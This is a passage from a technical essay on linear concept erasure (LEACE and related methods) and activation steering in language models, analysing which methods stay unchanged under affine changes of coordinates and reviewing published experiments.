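This is the general removal formula with v = c, w = Σ⁻¹c and m = μ. The readout Σ⁻¹c contains the coefficients from an ordinary least-squares regression of the label on the activation.

### Proof that the edit is equivariant

Multiplying out the projection gives

P = I − C(CᵀΣ⁻¹C)⁺CᵀΣ⁻¹.

The superscript + marks the pseudoinverse, which extends the ordinary inverse to matrices that lack one. It is needed here because, for a set of classes, the columns of C always add up to zero.

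Under h′ = Ah + t, the statistics become C′ = AC, Σ′ = AΣAᵀ and μ′ = Aμ + t. Therefore

C′ᵀΣ′⁻¹ = CᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹A⁻¹ = CᵀΣ⁻¹A⁻¹

C′ᵀΣ′⁻¹C′ = CᵀΣ⁻¹C

P′ = I − AC(CᵀΣ⁻¹C)⁺CᵀΣ⁻¹A⁻¹ = APA⁻¹.

The average also transforms correctly, so r′(h′) = A r(h) + t, which is the original edit written in the new coordinates. The proof also works for the covariances of a finite sample.

Whitening makes this possible. Whitening the same activations from two different coordinate systems gives results that differ only by a rotation or reflection, and rotations and reflections don't change the effect of orthogonal projection. The optimality result leads to the same conclusion, because minimizing ordinary squared length in the new coordinates is the same as minimizing the squared length defined by M = AᵀA in the old ones.

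### The running example

In the four-point example, the covariance matrix Σ of x₁ and x₂ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the label's covariances with x₁ and x₂ are c = (0, 1). The inverse of Σ has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), so the readout is Σ⁻¹c = (−1, 1), the weights that compute the label exactly. LEACE therefore subtracts x₂ − x₁ from the second coordinate, which sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₁). Its matrix P has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0).

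The oblique projection's mean squared change is the average of z², which is 1. Orthogonal projection sets x₂ to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. *LEACE* uses this comparison to show that an oblique projection can change activations less. Both edits move activations only along the second axis, so changing the inner product would multiply both numbers by the same factor.

In the coordinates (x₁, x₂ − x₁), the covariance matrix is the identity, so whitening changes nothing and LEACE is an ordinary orthogonal projection. It sets x₂ − x₁ to zero, which sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₁), as before. This map is the better of the two directional ablations compared earlier.

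### Gender in BERT's embeddings

The experiments in *LEACE* (2023) used short biographies labeled by gender and profession. The language model BERT turned each biography into a single embedding, and LEACE erased gender from the embeddings. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance.

In the same test, a classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent after the edit. The true-positive gap, which is the difference in how often the classifier recognizes women and men who work in the same profession, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

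A gap remains because LEACE equalizes average scores over all women and all men, but not among nurses or among surgeons, and because picking the profession with the highest score is not a linear operation. Refitting the classifier on the edited embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1 percent but also raised the gap to 0.158.

### Iterative nullspace projection

An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier for the concept, orthogonally projects out the classifier's weight vector, and repeats. This uses the weights as if they were a displacement, so both the result and the number of repetitions depend on the choice of coordinates.

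The running example shows how much information this can destroy. In the original coordinates, the classifier's weights point along (−1, 1). Projecting out this direction sends (1, 2) to (1.5, 1.5) and (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The average still depends on the label, so INLP needs a second step, which removes the direction (1, 1) and sets every activation to zero. In the alternative coordinates, the weights are (0, 1), and one step erases the label without changing x₁.

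*LEACE* compares INLP and LEACE on erasing part of speech, with 18 categories, from BERT embeddings. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of the embedding's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, the maximum rank of C for 18 categories.

The two methods also gave different results for where the model uses part-of-speech information. Both edited one layer at a time while BERT filled in missing words. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. Since INLP removes so much other information, the LEACE result is better evidence of where BERT uses parts of speech.

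### Removing parts of speech from every layer

Because LEACE does so little damage, one can apply it at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. Editing one layer changes the activations in later ones, so edits fitted to the unedited model may not erase the concept. Scrubbing instead fits and applies an edit at the first layer, runs the edited activations through to the next layer, and fits the next edit there.

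The test used about four million tokens per model to fit the edits and about four million more to measure the loss. The comparison method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), orthogonally projects out the column space of C. For a label with two values, this is directional ablation along the difference between the class averages. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

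| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
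| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the models depend on the directions that carry part-of-speech information. *LEACE* attributes SAL's higher losses to damage beyond the erasure of that information, and concludes that testing SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of parts of speech.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison mixes two causes. SAL ignores correlations between coordinates, and it also lacks a bias term, so it moves the average activation. In the shifted coordinates used earlier, which add 3 to x₂, the mean squared change is 11 for SAL and 1 for LEACE. Adding a bias term to SAL would reduce its figure to 2, so most of the difference there comes from the missing bias. Testing a version of SAL that restores the average would show how much of the gap in the table also comes from the missing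 bias. The random projections don't show this, because the average activation may extend much further along the part-of-speech directions than along random ones.

SAL's results also depend on whether the model's normalization gains are folded into the next weight matrices. Scrubbing edits the activations just after normalization, where the gains have already multiplied each coordinate. Folding moves that multiplication into the weights, which rescales the coordinates that scrubbing edits. LEACE makes the same intervention in both versions of the model, but SAL generally does not.

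After scrubbing with LEACE, three of the Pythia models had a higher loss than the predictor that ignores context. Losing information about parts of speech can't fully explain this, since that predictor does better with no information about context at all. The edited activations are probably unlike any that the later layers received in training, so these losses don't directly measure how much the models rely on parts of speech.

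### Directions in which nothing varies

The proof of equivariance assumes Σ is invertible. If the activations in the sample don't vary in some direction, Σ has no inverse, and *LEACE* uses a pseudoinverse that leaves such directions alone. The best edit is then no longer unique, because edits that differ only in how they treat those directions give the same result on the sample.

Suppose the sample contains only (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves a new activation, (0, 1), unchanged. In the coordinates (x₁ + x₂, x₂), the two sample activations keep the same numbers, so LEACE again sets the first coordinate to zero. But the new activation is now (1, 1), which LEACE changes to (0, 1), or (−1, 1) in the original coordinates. The change of coordinates therefore alters the result for the new activation, even though the results for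 the sample are the same.

When a sample has no more activations than coordinates, there is always a direction in which the sample doesn't vary. A direction can also be constant by design, as with the output of LayerNorm, which never varies along one particular direction. This second case is harmless because new activations don't vary in that direction either.

### Shrinkage, cutoffs and other adjustments

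Even when Σ has an inverse, a small sample estimates it badly. In a 2023 GitHub issue, *Use shrinkage for (cross-)covariance estimation*, Nora Belrose, the first author of the LEACE paper, reported adding shrinkage to the method's public code. The posted formula replaces the sample covariance S with

αS + (1 − α)(tr S/d)I,

where d is the number of coordinates and tr S is the sum of their variances. The added multiple of the identity is a hidden dot product, so the edit is no longer exactly equivariant.

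In the running example, tr S/d is 1.5. With α = 0.5, the adjusted covariance has rows (1.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.75), and the edit sends (1, 2) to (1, 0.4). In the alternative coordinates, the covariance is already the identity, so shrinkage has no effect and the edit still sends (1, 2) to (1, 1). As α falls to zero, the edit in the original coordinates becomes the orthogonal projection, except that it keeps the average in place.

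The concept still disappears from the sample, because erasure depends only on C. Shrinkage changes the readout, and so the damage to everything else. For a given covariance matrix, the weight on the identity is inversely proportional to the sample size. With millions of tokens, as in the scrubbing experiment, the weight should usually be small.

A numerical cutoff has a similar effect. Software has to treat variances below some cutoff as zero, and stretching the coordinates can move a direction's variance across that cutoff.

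The scrubbing experiments also included a fix for activations that grew without limit in some layers. If LEACE increased the total variance, the procedure mixed LEACE's matrix with SAL's until the total returned to its original value. The mixture still erases the concept, but both the total variance and SAL depend on the dot product. With exact covariances, LEACE can't increase the total variance, because the part it removes is uncorrelated with the part it keeps, so their covariance matrices add up to the original one. The fix can matter only when regularization, a cutoff or rounding makes the calculation inexact.

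### A different dataset gives a different edit

LEACE depends on the data, though not on the coordinates. If the network from the running example is given a new dataset in which x₁ and z agree three quarters of the time instead of half, the covariance matrix has the rows (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 3), and c = (0.5, 1.5). The readout is still (−1, 1), but the direction changes because inputs with label +1 now tend to have a higher x₁ as well.

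LEACE now sends (1, 2) to (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 3.5. With the original dataset, it gave (1, 1) and an output of 6. The new edit has to remove part of x₁ because a classifier could otherwise guess the label from x₁ alone. Removing it is correct for erasing the concept, but anyone who reads the change in output as the effect of z will partly be measuring the effect of x₁.

The guarantee applies to the distribution used to compute the averages and covariances, so an edit fitted to encyclopedia articles may still leave a difference between the class averages when the model processes computer code.

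### What remains for a nonlinear reader

Linear guardedness doesn't prevent nonlinear classifiers from recovering the concept, and the later layers of a network are nonlinear. Suppose an activation is always 0 in one class and is 1 or −1 with equal probability in the other. The class averages are equal, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the activation reveals the class.

*LEACE* suggests that hiding a concept from every nonlinear classifier without heavy damage is probably intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Earlier attempts with one family of nonlinear functions didn't generalize well to others. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) keep their nonlinear edits close to the region that natural activations occupy. Two versions of their method, MANCE, first apply a closed-form eraser and reach a better balance between erasure and damage than matched updates without this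 restriction. An equivariant first step doesn't make the whole method equivariant, so any distance or step size in the later stage needs its own test.

### SPLINCE: protecting a second label

When a concept is correlated with a useful label, LEACE removes some of the useful information. In the new dataset, x₁ had covariances of 1 and 1.5 with the two coordinates before the edit, and 0.75 with each afterwards. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduced SPLINCE, called SPLICE in an early version, to prevent this loss. SPLINCE erases the concept while keeping the activation's covariance with a chosen task label unchanged, and it makes the smallest change of any edit that does both.

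If d is the covariance of the activation with the task label, the edit must satisfy Pc = 0 and Pd = d. It still moves activations along c, but its readout now has to give zero on d:

w = Σ⁻¹(c − κd), where κ = cᵀΣ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

Substituting confirms that wᵀd = 0. The number κ is the same in every coordinate system, and Σ⁻¹c and Σ⁻¹d both transform as probe weights do, so w does too. SPLINCE therefore passes the test for all affine maps, with the same caveats about zero variance and shrinkage. If c and d are parallel, no edit can erase one label and protect the other.

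If x₁ is the task label, then d = (1, 1.5) and κ = 0.5, which gives w = (−1.5, 1). SPLINCE sends (1, 2) to about (0.67, 1) and (1, 0) to (2, 3). The covariances with x₁ are still 1 and 1.5, and those with z are zero. The mean squared change is 3.33, compared with 2.5 for LEACE.

Holstege and colleagues also prove that the choice between LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE makes no difference to a linear classifier refitted afterwards without regularization. All three edits remove exactly the directions in C, so a new classifier can compute the same set of scores after any of the three. The choice matters when the later computation stays fixed, as in an intervention on a trained network.

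### Using a better guess of the label

We can rewrite LEACE in a form that makes two of its successors easy to test. Let f be a prediction of the label, with average f̄ and covariance matrix F. Then

r(h) = h − CF⁺(f − f̄).

- LEACE uses the best linear prediction of the label from the activation.
- Free Form LEACE uses the best prediction of any kind, E[z | h].
- Oracle LEACE uses the true label, so the researcher must know it for every input.

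In each case, f has the same value in all affine coordinates and the columns of C are displacements, so all three edits are equivariant. Each edit makes the smallest change possible given the information it uses, whichever inner product is used to measure the change.

Unlike the others, oracle LEACE doesn't use the covariance of the activations, so it remains equivariant when some directions have no variance, and it doesn't need covariance shrinkage. For two classes of equal size, it shifts each class toward the other by half the difference between their averages.

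EleutherAI warns that Oracle LEACE can make a concept easier to find by nonlinear means. Suppose the activation is 0, 0 or 3 in one class and always 0 in the other. The class averages are 1 and 0, so Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.5 from the first class and adds 0.5 to the second. The values become −0.5, −0.5 and 2.5 in the first class and 0.5 in the second. Most activations in the first class used to match those in the second, but now the classes share no values, so a nonlinear classifier can tell them apart. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on such data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI expects the method to be most useful for frozen models, which can't learn to use the traces it leaves.

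Free Form LEACE avoids this problem because it uses only the activation. However, E[z | h] is difficult to estimate, and EleutherAI suggests using a neural network. The exact formula is equivariant, but a trained network's estimate can depend on the coordinates through its starting weights, step size and regularization.

### Removing only what two representations strongly share

Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) adapt the same whitening to medical models in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*. They want to know what a model trained on raw data uses beyond the features that clinicians select. Full erasure would remove every raw feature with even a slight correlation to the clinicians' features. Their method, SCCR, removes only directions whose canonical correlation with those features reaches a threshold.

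SCCR uses canonical correlations because the coordinates of learned embeddings are arbitrary. With exact covariances, it is equivariant by the same argument as LEACE. But SCCR adds a ridge, a small multiple of the identity, to each covariance matrix before whitening, which makes the result depend on the coordinates again.

For example, suppose a feature has variance 1 in both representations and a correlation of 0.7 between them, with the ridge fixed at 0.1. The regularized correlation is 0.7/1.1, or about 0.64, so a threshold of 0.4 removes the feature. Dividing the feature's coordinate in the raw embedding by ten lowers the regularized correlation to about 0.20, and the feature stays. A little regularization changes LEACE's edit only slightly, but in SCCR it can determine whether a direction is removed at all. This is why the proof that SCCR is stable under small errors in the covariances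 assumes a gap between the threshold and the nearest correlation.

Their experiments on synthetic images also show that a linear edit can leave behind much of the information about a factor. After SCCR, a linear probe could explain only about 5 percent of the variance in a strongly shared factor, but a quadratic probe could explain 82 percent.

### LEACE as a measuring instrument

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses LEACE to measure how much information two concepts share. The measure, interference, is the relative drop in how well a probe can recover one concept after the other is erased. In the dataset where x₁ and z agree three quarters of the time, a linear probe explains all the variance in x₁ before z is erased and 75 percent afterwards, so the interference is 0.25. In the original dataset, the interference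 is zero.

This score does not depend on the choice of affine coordinates if neither the erasure nor the probe does. An unpenalized least-squares probe meets this condition, but a penalized one does not.

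## Adding a steering vector and setting its strength

Steering adds a fixed vector v to an activation h at a chosen strength α, giving h + αv, whereas ablation and erasure remove something from the activation. The most common recipe for choosing the direction passes the test for all affine maps, but many ways of setting the strength do not.

### Why addition doesn't depend on affine coordinates

If v is a displacement, it becomes Av under h′ = Ah + t, and

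h′ + αAv = A(h + αv) + t.

The right-hand side is the original result written in the new coordinates, with the same α. Steering is therefore equivariant under every affine map, as long as the method for computing v produces a displacement.

The most common recipe for a steering vector takes the difference between two class averages, v = μ₁ − μ₀. Both averages transform as activations do, so the shift t cancels and v becomes Av. The same holds for the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, or the average difference over many pairs. Some other recipes produce vectors that don't transform this way. The difference between coordinatewise medians depends on the axes. The leading principal component, the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, depends on the inner product because, as Yao and colleagues note, ranking directions by variance requires one. Probe weights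 don't transform as displacements.

In the running example, the class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so their difference is v = (0, 2). Adding v to (1, 0) gives (1, 2) and raises the output from 4 to 8. In the coordinates (x₁, x₂ − x₁), the difference is again (0, 2), and adding it moves the same starting point from (1, −1) to (1, 1), which is (1, 2) in the original coordinates.

### Curved coordinates

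Suppose a site holds a single number, which is 1 for one class and 2 for the other, so the difference between the classes is v = 1. Adding v sends 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. In cubed coordinates, the same steps go from 1 to 8 and from 8 to 27, and adding one fixed number can't produce both. Computing v from the cubed values gives 8 − 1 = 7, and adding 7 sends 8 to 15. In the original coordinates, that is about 2.47 instead of 3.

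Every map that isn't affine has this problem. If T(h + αv) = T(h) + αv′ for every h, v and α, then T(h) − T(0) preserves scaling and addition, so T is affine, as in the proof for mean ablation.

### Steering along a curve

Even in the model's own coordinates, a straight line may be a poor path for steering. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The average activations for the seven answers lie in order around a loop. If they were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the center, far from the average activation for any day.

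Their alternative, manifold steering, follows the loop:

1. Reduce the activations to their first 64 principal components.
2. Average the activations of all prompts that have the same answer.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the averages and give each point on it a coordinate u.
4. Move u steadily from the starting answer to the final one, replacing the activation's 64 components with the matching point on the curve.

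For comparison, they moved along the straight line between the two averages. At 50 points on each path, they measured how far the model's output probabilities were from a curve fitted to its unsteered outputs. The table gives the cumulative distance, where lower means more natural.

| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
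| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

When steering followed the curve, the most likely answer moved through neighboring days or letters in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between answers that aren't neighbors, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any answer.

Wurgaft and colleagues found the same contrast when the model had to learn a layout of words from the prompt. On a 5-by-5 grid, steering along one dimension barely changed the position along the other. They also trained a network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The predicted car was blurred or in an ambiguous position halfway along the straight path, but it moved smoothly uphill along the curve.

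The language-model comparison changes both the shape of the path and how much of the activation is replaced. The straight-line method replaced the whole activation, while the curved method replaced only 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of the improvement may come from keeping the rest. Testing a straight path within the same 64 components would separate the two effects.

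A reverse experiment is less affected by this problem. They searched within the first 32 of those components for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. The search started from a straight line, but the paths it found matched the activation curve better than straight paths did. The R² was 0.77 compared with 0.42 for days, and 0.47 compared with 0.24 for ages.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe linear steering as assuming a Euclidean geometry. The straight path itself requires a weaker assumption, because it is the same path in all affine coordinates and the shortest one under any constant inner product.

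Manifold steering depends on the dot product, which determines the 64 principal components and, for days and months, u, an angle in the plane of the first two components. The rest of the method adds no such dependence. For letters and ages, u is the position in the sequence, and each point on the curve is a weighted sum of the averages with weights that add up to one, so the point transforms as an activation does. The method passes the test at this site, an RMSNorm residual stream with the gains folded in. It is not equivariant under curved maps, because it averages activations.

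### What "strength 1" does

When v is the difference between class averages, kept at its original length, a strength of α = 1 moves the average of one class onto the average of the other, and α = 0.5 moves it halfway. This holds in all affine coordinates.

Many researchers instead scale v to length 1 before multiplying by α. In the new coordinates this gives Av/|Av|, which has the right direction, but its length depends on the inner product. In the running example, the unit vector is (0, 1), and adding it raises the output by 2. Measuring the second coordinate in units ten times smaller changes x₂ to 10x₂ and reduces its weight in the next layer from 2 to 0.2. The unit vector is still (0, 1), but adding it now raises the output by 0.2.

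The table shows what strength 1 adds to the output for the activation (1, 0) under five conventions.

| Length of the added vector | Original coordinates | Second axis rescaled by 10 | Coordinates (x₁, x₂ − x₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, unchanged | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Length 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Length of the activation being steered | 2 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Standard deviation of activations along v | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2 |
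| Length 1 as the covariance measures it | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last convention adds v/√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. It passes for all affine maps because

(Av)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = vᵀΣ⁻¹v.

When v is the difference between class averages, this moves the activation by one standard deviation of the LEACE readout. As with LEACE, Σ must be invertible, and any shrinkage reintroduces a dot product.

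Scaling v to length 1 leaves the steering strength dependent on coordinates, even in an RMSNorm residual stream, because the architecture allows a change of overall scale. Two equivalent versions of one model can have activations of length 10 and length 1,000, and a vector of length 5 is large relative to the first but negligible relative to the second. Stating the strength as a fraction of the typical activation length removes the dependence on overall scale, though it still relies on the dot product to define length.

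### Conventions in three steering methods

Yao and colleagues compare the conventions of three widely used methods:

- Activation Addition leaves the difference between activations at its original length.
- Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) averages the differences over many examples, then equalizes the lengths of the vectors for different behaviors. It doesn't equalize them across layers, although activations in the residual stream grow longer from layer to layer.
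- Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) scales the direction to length 1 and multiplies it by the standard deviation of activations along it.

A coefficient from one method therefore can't be reused in another. In Activation Addition, α has the same meaning in all affine coordinates, but that meaning depends on the prompt pair, because a pair with a stronger contrast gives a longer vector.

Equalizing vector lengths in CAA makes the relative steering strength of two behaviors depend on the coordinates. Suppose their vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which have equal lengths. Multiplying the second coordinate by ten changes them to (2, 0) and (0, 20). Setting both lengths to the average, 11, gives (11, 0) and (0, 11). In the original coordinates, these are (11, 0) and (0, 1.1), so the displacement for the first behavior is now ten times as large as for the second.

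For ITI, Yao and colleagues show that multiplying by the standard deviation makes the added vector transform correctly under rotations and uniform scaling. But ITI steers individual attention heads, where the architecture allows any invertible linear map on the values. The fourth row of the table could therefore describe two versions of one head, with the same setting adding 2.8 to the output in one and 2 in the other. (ITI can also use probe weights as its direction, which raises a separate problem.)

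Some researchers state how they chose the vector's length. Yao and colleagues cite Wollschläger and colleagues, who learned a refusal direction by optimization and then scaled it to the length of the difference between class averages. Comparing the lengths of vectors that point in different directions requires an inner product, but readers can at least see which one they used.

### Rotating activations and keeping their length

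Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Rotational methods control the two separately. Let s be a steering vector of length 1, r the length of h, and u the unit vector along the part of h at right angles to s. Spherical steering sets the cosine between the activation and s to a chosen value γ and keeps the length:

h ↦ r(γs + √(1 − γ²)u).

Spherical steering depends on the dot product and the origin, because it uses lengths and cosines measured from zero. In the running example, take s = (0, 1) and γ = 0.6. The activation (1, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.6), and the output rises from 4 to 4.6. With the second axis rescaled by ten, the same setting lowers the output to 3.5, and in the coordinates (x₁, x₂ − x₁) it raises the output to 8.4. In an RMSNorm residual stream with the gains folded in, spherical steering gives the same result in all allowed coordinates, because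 the allowed maps preserve angles and keep the origin in place.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the idea behind these methods, that a concept is stored in an activation's direction and not in its length. They used seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and data on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. The accuracy of linear probes never differed by more than one percentage point between the original activations and activations scaled to length 1. Probes given only the length scored between 45 and 58 percent, close to chance, so the length carries almost no linearly usable information about these concepts.

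They then compared six ways of steering in the residual stream, three quarters of the way through each model:

- adding a fixed multiple of s (they call this CAA, although s has length 1)
- doing the same and then restoring the original length
- adding to each activation whatever multiple of s gives it the cosine γ
- rotating every activation toward s by the same angle
- spherical steering
- spherical steering followed by multiplying the length by a number β

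Rescaling activations to their original length after adding a fixed vector made little difference. Rotating every activation by the same angle also keeps its length, but at high strengths it raised perplexity far more than addition did, so keeping the length fixed is not enough to preserve a model's fluency. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the difference to how the change in angle varies between tokens. The unusually long activations at the first token may contribute, because adding a fixed vector barely turns them, while a fixed rotation turns them as far as any other activation.

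For any given activation, the third and fifth methods produce the same direction and differ only in the length of the result. At high γ, the version that lets the length grow had much lower perplexity. Varying β tests the effect of length directly. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the average gain on the steering tasks in percentage points.

| γ | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task gain, β = 1 | Task gain, β = 1.2 |
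|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that an activation's angle controls the concept while its length controls stability. The data support this, but extra length helps mainly where steering has already ruined the text. At γ = 0.7, a longer activation cuts perplexity by a factor of 1.8, but perplexity is still more than 80 times its normal value. At γ = 0.3, which gives most of the available task gain with much less damage to the text, length hardly matters.

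One suggested explanation is that a longer activation has more room for information other than the concept. RMSNorm may provide a more specific mechanism. The next layer divides the activation by its length, so it receives the same input and computes the same update whatever β is. Adding that update to a longer activation changes its direction less, so a larger β reduces the influence of later layers relative to what is already in the residual stream.

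### One intervention in two coordinate systems

When researchers say that many steering vectors are equivalent, they may mean either that the vectors are the same intervention written in different coordinates or that they are different interventions with similar effects.

In the running example, adding (1, 1) raises both coordinates by 1 and the output by 5. In the coordinates (x₁, x₂ − x₁), the same intervention adds (1, 0), and the output also rises by 5. But adding (1, 0) in the original network raises the output by only 3. Adding Av has the same effect as adding v only if the weights change along with the coordinates.

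Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that steering vectors are non-identifiable, meaning that a model's behavior doesn't determine which vector produced it. Part of their proof is the rule v′ = Av, which converts a steering vector to new coordinates. In an appendix, they treat this as an ambiguity that persists when the weights aren't fixed, since infinitely many pairs of weights and vectors give the same behavior. However, all those pairs describe the same intervention in different coordinates. The rule shows that the numbers in a steering vector mean nothing without a coordinate system, but it doesn't provide a second way to steer a given model. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that nobody can exploit these symmetries in a model with frozen weights.

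### Different interventions with the same effect

The other part of their proof does concern a single model. For a small steering vector, the change in the output is approximately αJv, where the matrix J contains the derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v₀ is in the null space of J, and

J(v + v₀) = Jv.

To this approximation, adding v has the same effect on the output as adding v + v₀. In the running example, J = (3, 2), so adding v₀ = (2, −3) has no effect. Adding (0, 2) raises the output by 4, and so does adding (2, −1).

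These are different interventions in every coordinate system, because an invertible A never sends v₀ to zero. Their equivalence also holds in every coordinate system, since J becomes JA⁻¹ and JA⁻¹Av₀ = Jv₀ = 0. But they affect other measurements differently. The readout x₂ − x₁, which gives the label, rises by 2 under the first and falls by 3 under the second.

In a language model, J differs between prompts, so a vector has no effect in general only if it is in the null space of J for every prompt. Considering more prompts rules out more vectors only if those prompts add sensitivity to new directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath put the effective rank of J, the number of singular values above a small fraction of the largest, at 57 out of 4,096 dimensions for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B. The remaining 99 and 93 percent of dimensions may have weak effects instead of none. Unlike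 the exact null space, the effective rank depends on the inner product.

### What the experiments on equivalence show

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the prediction by adding a random vector at right angles to v and comparing how strongly the generated text showed a trait, such as formality. They measured the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. In an early version of the paper, they reported values between 0.05 and 0.16 for three traits in two models on standard prompts.

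In the current version the added vectors have length 1, but the paper doesn't report the length of v. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees, and almost any theory would predict a similar effect. If v has length 1, the same addition turns it by 45 degrees, and the result is much more interesting.

A small difference also means little if steering had little effect. In the early version, the random perpendicular vector alone achieved 96 to 102 percent of the effect attributed to v. It is more likely that the trait scores barely responded to steering than that random directions make text formal, polite or funny as well as the steering vector does.

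Other results from the early version also weaken the claim. The paper predicted that the scores under v and under the altered vector would be highly correlated, but the correlations were between −0.03 and 0.41. A further experiment used the standard prompts and three other kinds, including medical topics and tweets. In all 24 conditions, d was above the paper's threshold, with values between 0.21 and 0.63.

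A test with added vectors as long as v avoids the problem of size. In that test, the added vector changed the next-token scores 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as steering did, whereas a vector in the null space would have barely changed them. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that such changes are like turbulence, which doesn't push the trait in any consistent direction. Here they are defending a weaker claim, that the trait score stays the same while the output changes.

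The paper also compares the change from the added vector with the difference between steering with v and steering with an unrelated random vector. In the early version, the ratio of the first to the second was between 0.49 and 0.90, and the paper counts any value below 1 as evidence of equivalence. But the denominator contains the effects of two unrelated vectors and the numerator only one. If all the vectors have effects of similar size and unrelated direction, the expected ratio is about 1/√2, or 0.71, even if the vectors are not equivalent, and the six reported values average 0.70.

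The current version also compares steering vectors from two extraction methods, one of which uses a principal component. The cosines between the vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the trait scores differed by less than d = 0.27. This is weak evidence that quite different directions have the same effect, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and, in the linear approximation, reversing a vector reverses its effect. The scores can match under either sign only if both vectors have small effects. The comparison would be convincing if each vector, with its sign fixed in advance, clearly changed the trait relative to the unsteered model.

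The null-space argument is sound as linear algebra, but these experiments don't establish that other vectors can effectively replace the extracted ones. Braun (2025) provides better evidence in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which tested CAA on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behavior and personality. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in distinct directions but performed similarly overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors. Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the differences between individual training pairs pointed in similar directions.

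Two interventions can have similar effects on one measure and different effects on another. Aparin and Gaintseva applied spherical steering, then rotated the part of the activation orthogonal to s by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, which left the activation's length and its cosine with s unchanged. Scores on the steering tasks fell by about one percentage point or less, but perplexity rose by more than 20 percent.

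## Steering with probe weights: why a metric is needed and where to get one

Researchers often steer with a probe by adding its weights w to the activation h, giving h + αw. Yao and colleagues cite two examples. Bhalla and colleagues add both probe weights and steering vectors to activations, and compare the two by cosine similarity. The original ITI experiments tried both probe weights and differences between class means as steering directions. Only a displacement can be added to an activation in a coordinate-independent way. Probe weights transform differently from displacements, by the inverse transpose of the change-of-coordinates matrix, so h + αw depends on the choice of coordinates.

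In the running example, the probe weights w are (−1, 1), the difference v between the class averages is (0, 2), and their cosine is 0.71. In the coordinates (x₁, x₂ − x₁), w becomes (0, 1), v is still (0, 2), and their cosine is 1. The product wᵀv is 2 in both systems, because it is how much adding v raises the readout.

The table shows what each addition does to the network, which computes 5x₁ + 2z + 1.

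| Vector added | As a displacement in original coordinates | Change in x₁ | Change in label readout | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights, original coordinates | (−1, 1) | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Probe weights, alternative coordinates | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Difference between averages, either system | (0, 2) | 0 | +2 | +4 |

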